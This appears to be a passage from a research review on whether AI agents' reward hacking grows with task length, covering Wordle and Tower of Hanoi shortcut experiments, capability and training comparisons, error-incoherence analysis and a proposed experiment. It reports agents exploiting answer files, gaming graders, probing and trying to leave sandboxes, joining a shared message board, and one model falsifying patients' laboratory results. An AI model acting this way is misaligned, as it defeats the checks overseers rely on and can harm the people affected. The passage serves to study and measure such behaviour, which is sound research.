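The per-step model assumes that one violation has no effect on the next. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested this assumption with games. They gave agents files containing planted shortcuts, such as the answer to a puzzle, and software recorded whenever an agent used one. One experiment used Wordle, a puzzle in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The agents played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones.

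Two of the five models never cheated in this set-up. The other three, which played 20 ten-game sessions each, often played several games before first using the answer file, but after that they almost always used it again. If an agent starts cheating in the third game and continues, eight of its ten games are worthless. This pattern would not change *V*, which depends only on the first violation, but it makes starting to cheat several games into a long session much more harmful than a single lapse.

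There are two simpler explanations for the hacking that Roth and colleagues call "addictive". An agent that has found the answer file knows where to look next time, so cheating takes less effort. A session in which an agent cheats once is also more likely to involve a model that cheats readily. The researchers could test the first explanation by hiding the file somewhere new after each game. The seriousness of the cheating is also debatable, because the instructions required agents to follow the rules of the game but did not mention reading other files.

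Another of their experiments helps to separate difficulty from length. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which makes the game shorter. They also used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. They made it harder by adding disks, which makes it longer, since three disks need at least 7 moves and seven need at least 127. Cheating rose with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. The individual results are rough because each combination had only ten runs, but they suggest that difficulty can increase cheating even when the task doesn't get longer.

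OpenAI reports that in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, the longer it allowed an agent to work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. It measured the length of the work in reasoning tokens and gave its agents a range of budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy. It adds that its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to forbidden methods as time went on.

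OpenAI set these budgets in advance, so cheating could not have changed them. This makes them better evidence than a comparison of short and long runs. But a larger budget matters most to an agent that can't finish, and nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. So the effect of a large budget may depend on the task being impossible.

Each new message made the board easier to find and more useful to join, so agents were more likely to join as more of the others did. With thousands of agents sharing one system, the total amount of work may matter more than the length of any single run.

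### Do more capable models cheat more?

Developers will give the longest tasks to their most capable models, so the trend depends partly on whether more capable models are more or less likely to commit a violation at each step. Rogero, who reviewed the evidence in September 2026, calls it mixed. In a report by Cursor, more capable models generally cheated more, except for GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with smaller gaps for more capable models.

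Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. *ImpossibleBench* counts only cheating that works, which makes capable models look worse if their attempts succeed more often. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests also includes failures that don't involve cheating, which are more common in weak models, so it makes capable models look better. Even if every model were equally willing to cheat, the two methods could produce opposite trends.

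Two other studies avoid much of this problem and find no clear trend. In Roth and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3 percent of the games in which it did not cheat, the highest rate of the 12 models, and Gemma 4 won 39.6 percent, the lowest. Both models used the shortcuts almost equally often, at 9.5 and 9.0 percent. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded about 88 percent of the time, but on the standard tasks Opus 4.5 never cheated and o3 cheated in 11.8 percent of runs.

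Training seems to make a bigger difference than ability. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The models differ in other ways too, so Thaman doesn't treat the comparison as proof that reinforcement learning caused the whole difference. But the gap is much larger than the one between the standard and hard versions of the tasks.

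Protecting tasks better also reduced cheating. When Thaman restricted access to the grader's files, checked intermediate steps and made the format rules stricter, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no change in how often agents succeeded. In the per-step model, making every task an eighth as long would have roughly the same effect.

The best evidence that reward hacking need not increase with task length is that some models almost never do it on long tasks. Opus 4.7 attempted a bypass once in 200 runs on tasks that take people weeks, and MiniMax M2.7 submitted none in 100 long runs. But Opus 4.7 often tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's simulations, and MiniMax M2.7 falsified patients' laboratory results in a much shorter test. A long project is likely to involve several kinds of limit, so a good record with graders does not show that a model will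 respect the others. Zero bypasses in 100 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

### Random mistakes or a consistent aim?

Agents could also fail on long tasks by losing track of what they are doing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hot Mess of AI* that as problems get longer, failures look more like accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

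They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Variance is the part that changes between attempts, as when a model picks a different wrong answer each time. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when they are entirely inconsistent.

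The tests included science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. This could be because those questions were harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning or more actions were still more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

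Long reasoning may be a symptom of a model's confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to correct their mistakes. Incoherence can therefore rise with the length of a model's reasoning but fall when a developer allows the model to reason for longer.

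These results are evidence against the idea that long tasks will naturally make agents single-mindedly pursue a wrong goal, but they are much weaker evidence against growth in reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe that the reward in their tasks had no meaningful flaw, so a model could not do well by pursuing the wrong thing. They write that where the reward is badly specified, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. They conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

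Violations that happen by chance can still become common over a long task. If each run scores 1 when it contains a violation and 0 when it doesn't, and *q* is the share of runs with a violation, then the average squared error is *q*, the squared bias is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), since the correct score is always 0. Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore 1 − *q*. With an independent 0.1 percent chance of a violation at each step, it is 0.99 over 10 steps and 0.37 over 1,000. Over a long enough task, the violations count as consistent behaviour even though the agent never acquires a wrong goal.

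Something like this happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempted to cheat in every run of several long tasks. By this measure, its cheating on those tasks was completely coherent, although it may have made many random mistakes in its honest work. Those mistakes could even have contributed to the cheating, since an agent that keeps failing has more reason to look for a shortcut.

### How to isolate length

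A direct test would compare one long run with many short ones. Researchers could prepare 100 small programming repairs of similar difficulty, each with a known shortcut. One group of agents would do each repair as a separate task with no memory of the others. Another group would do all 100 in a single run. Both groups would have the same tools, graders and budget per repair, and so the same number of chances to cheat.

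If length matters only because it gives an agent more chances to cheat, a run of 100 repairs should contain a violation about as often as a batch of 100 separate repairs. If long runs contain violations more often, working for a long time must itself make an agent more likely to cheat at each step. Measuring the violation rate at each position in the run would show whether the chance rises gradually or jumps after the first violation.

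The repairs would have to be independent, so that an early mistake could not make later repairs impossible. In half of the long runs, the researchers could change the shortcut after every repair. Comparing the two halves would show how much of any increase came from an agent reusing a trick it had found. The researchers could also make a fixed share of the repairs impossible, and separately vary the difficulty of the repairs and whether the agent can check its own work. The results should include both failed and successful attempts to cheat.

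The main obstacle is cost. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 1 and 2 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each group. At the 5 to 50 dollars per run that Thaman paid, each group would cost between 11,500 and 115,000 dollars. Desai and colleagues report that a single very long run can cost hundreds of dollars. A model that cheats often would be much cheaper to study, because detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 20 percent takes only about 200 runs per group. But the results might not apply to models with near-zero rates, which are the ones people are most likely to trust with long tasks.
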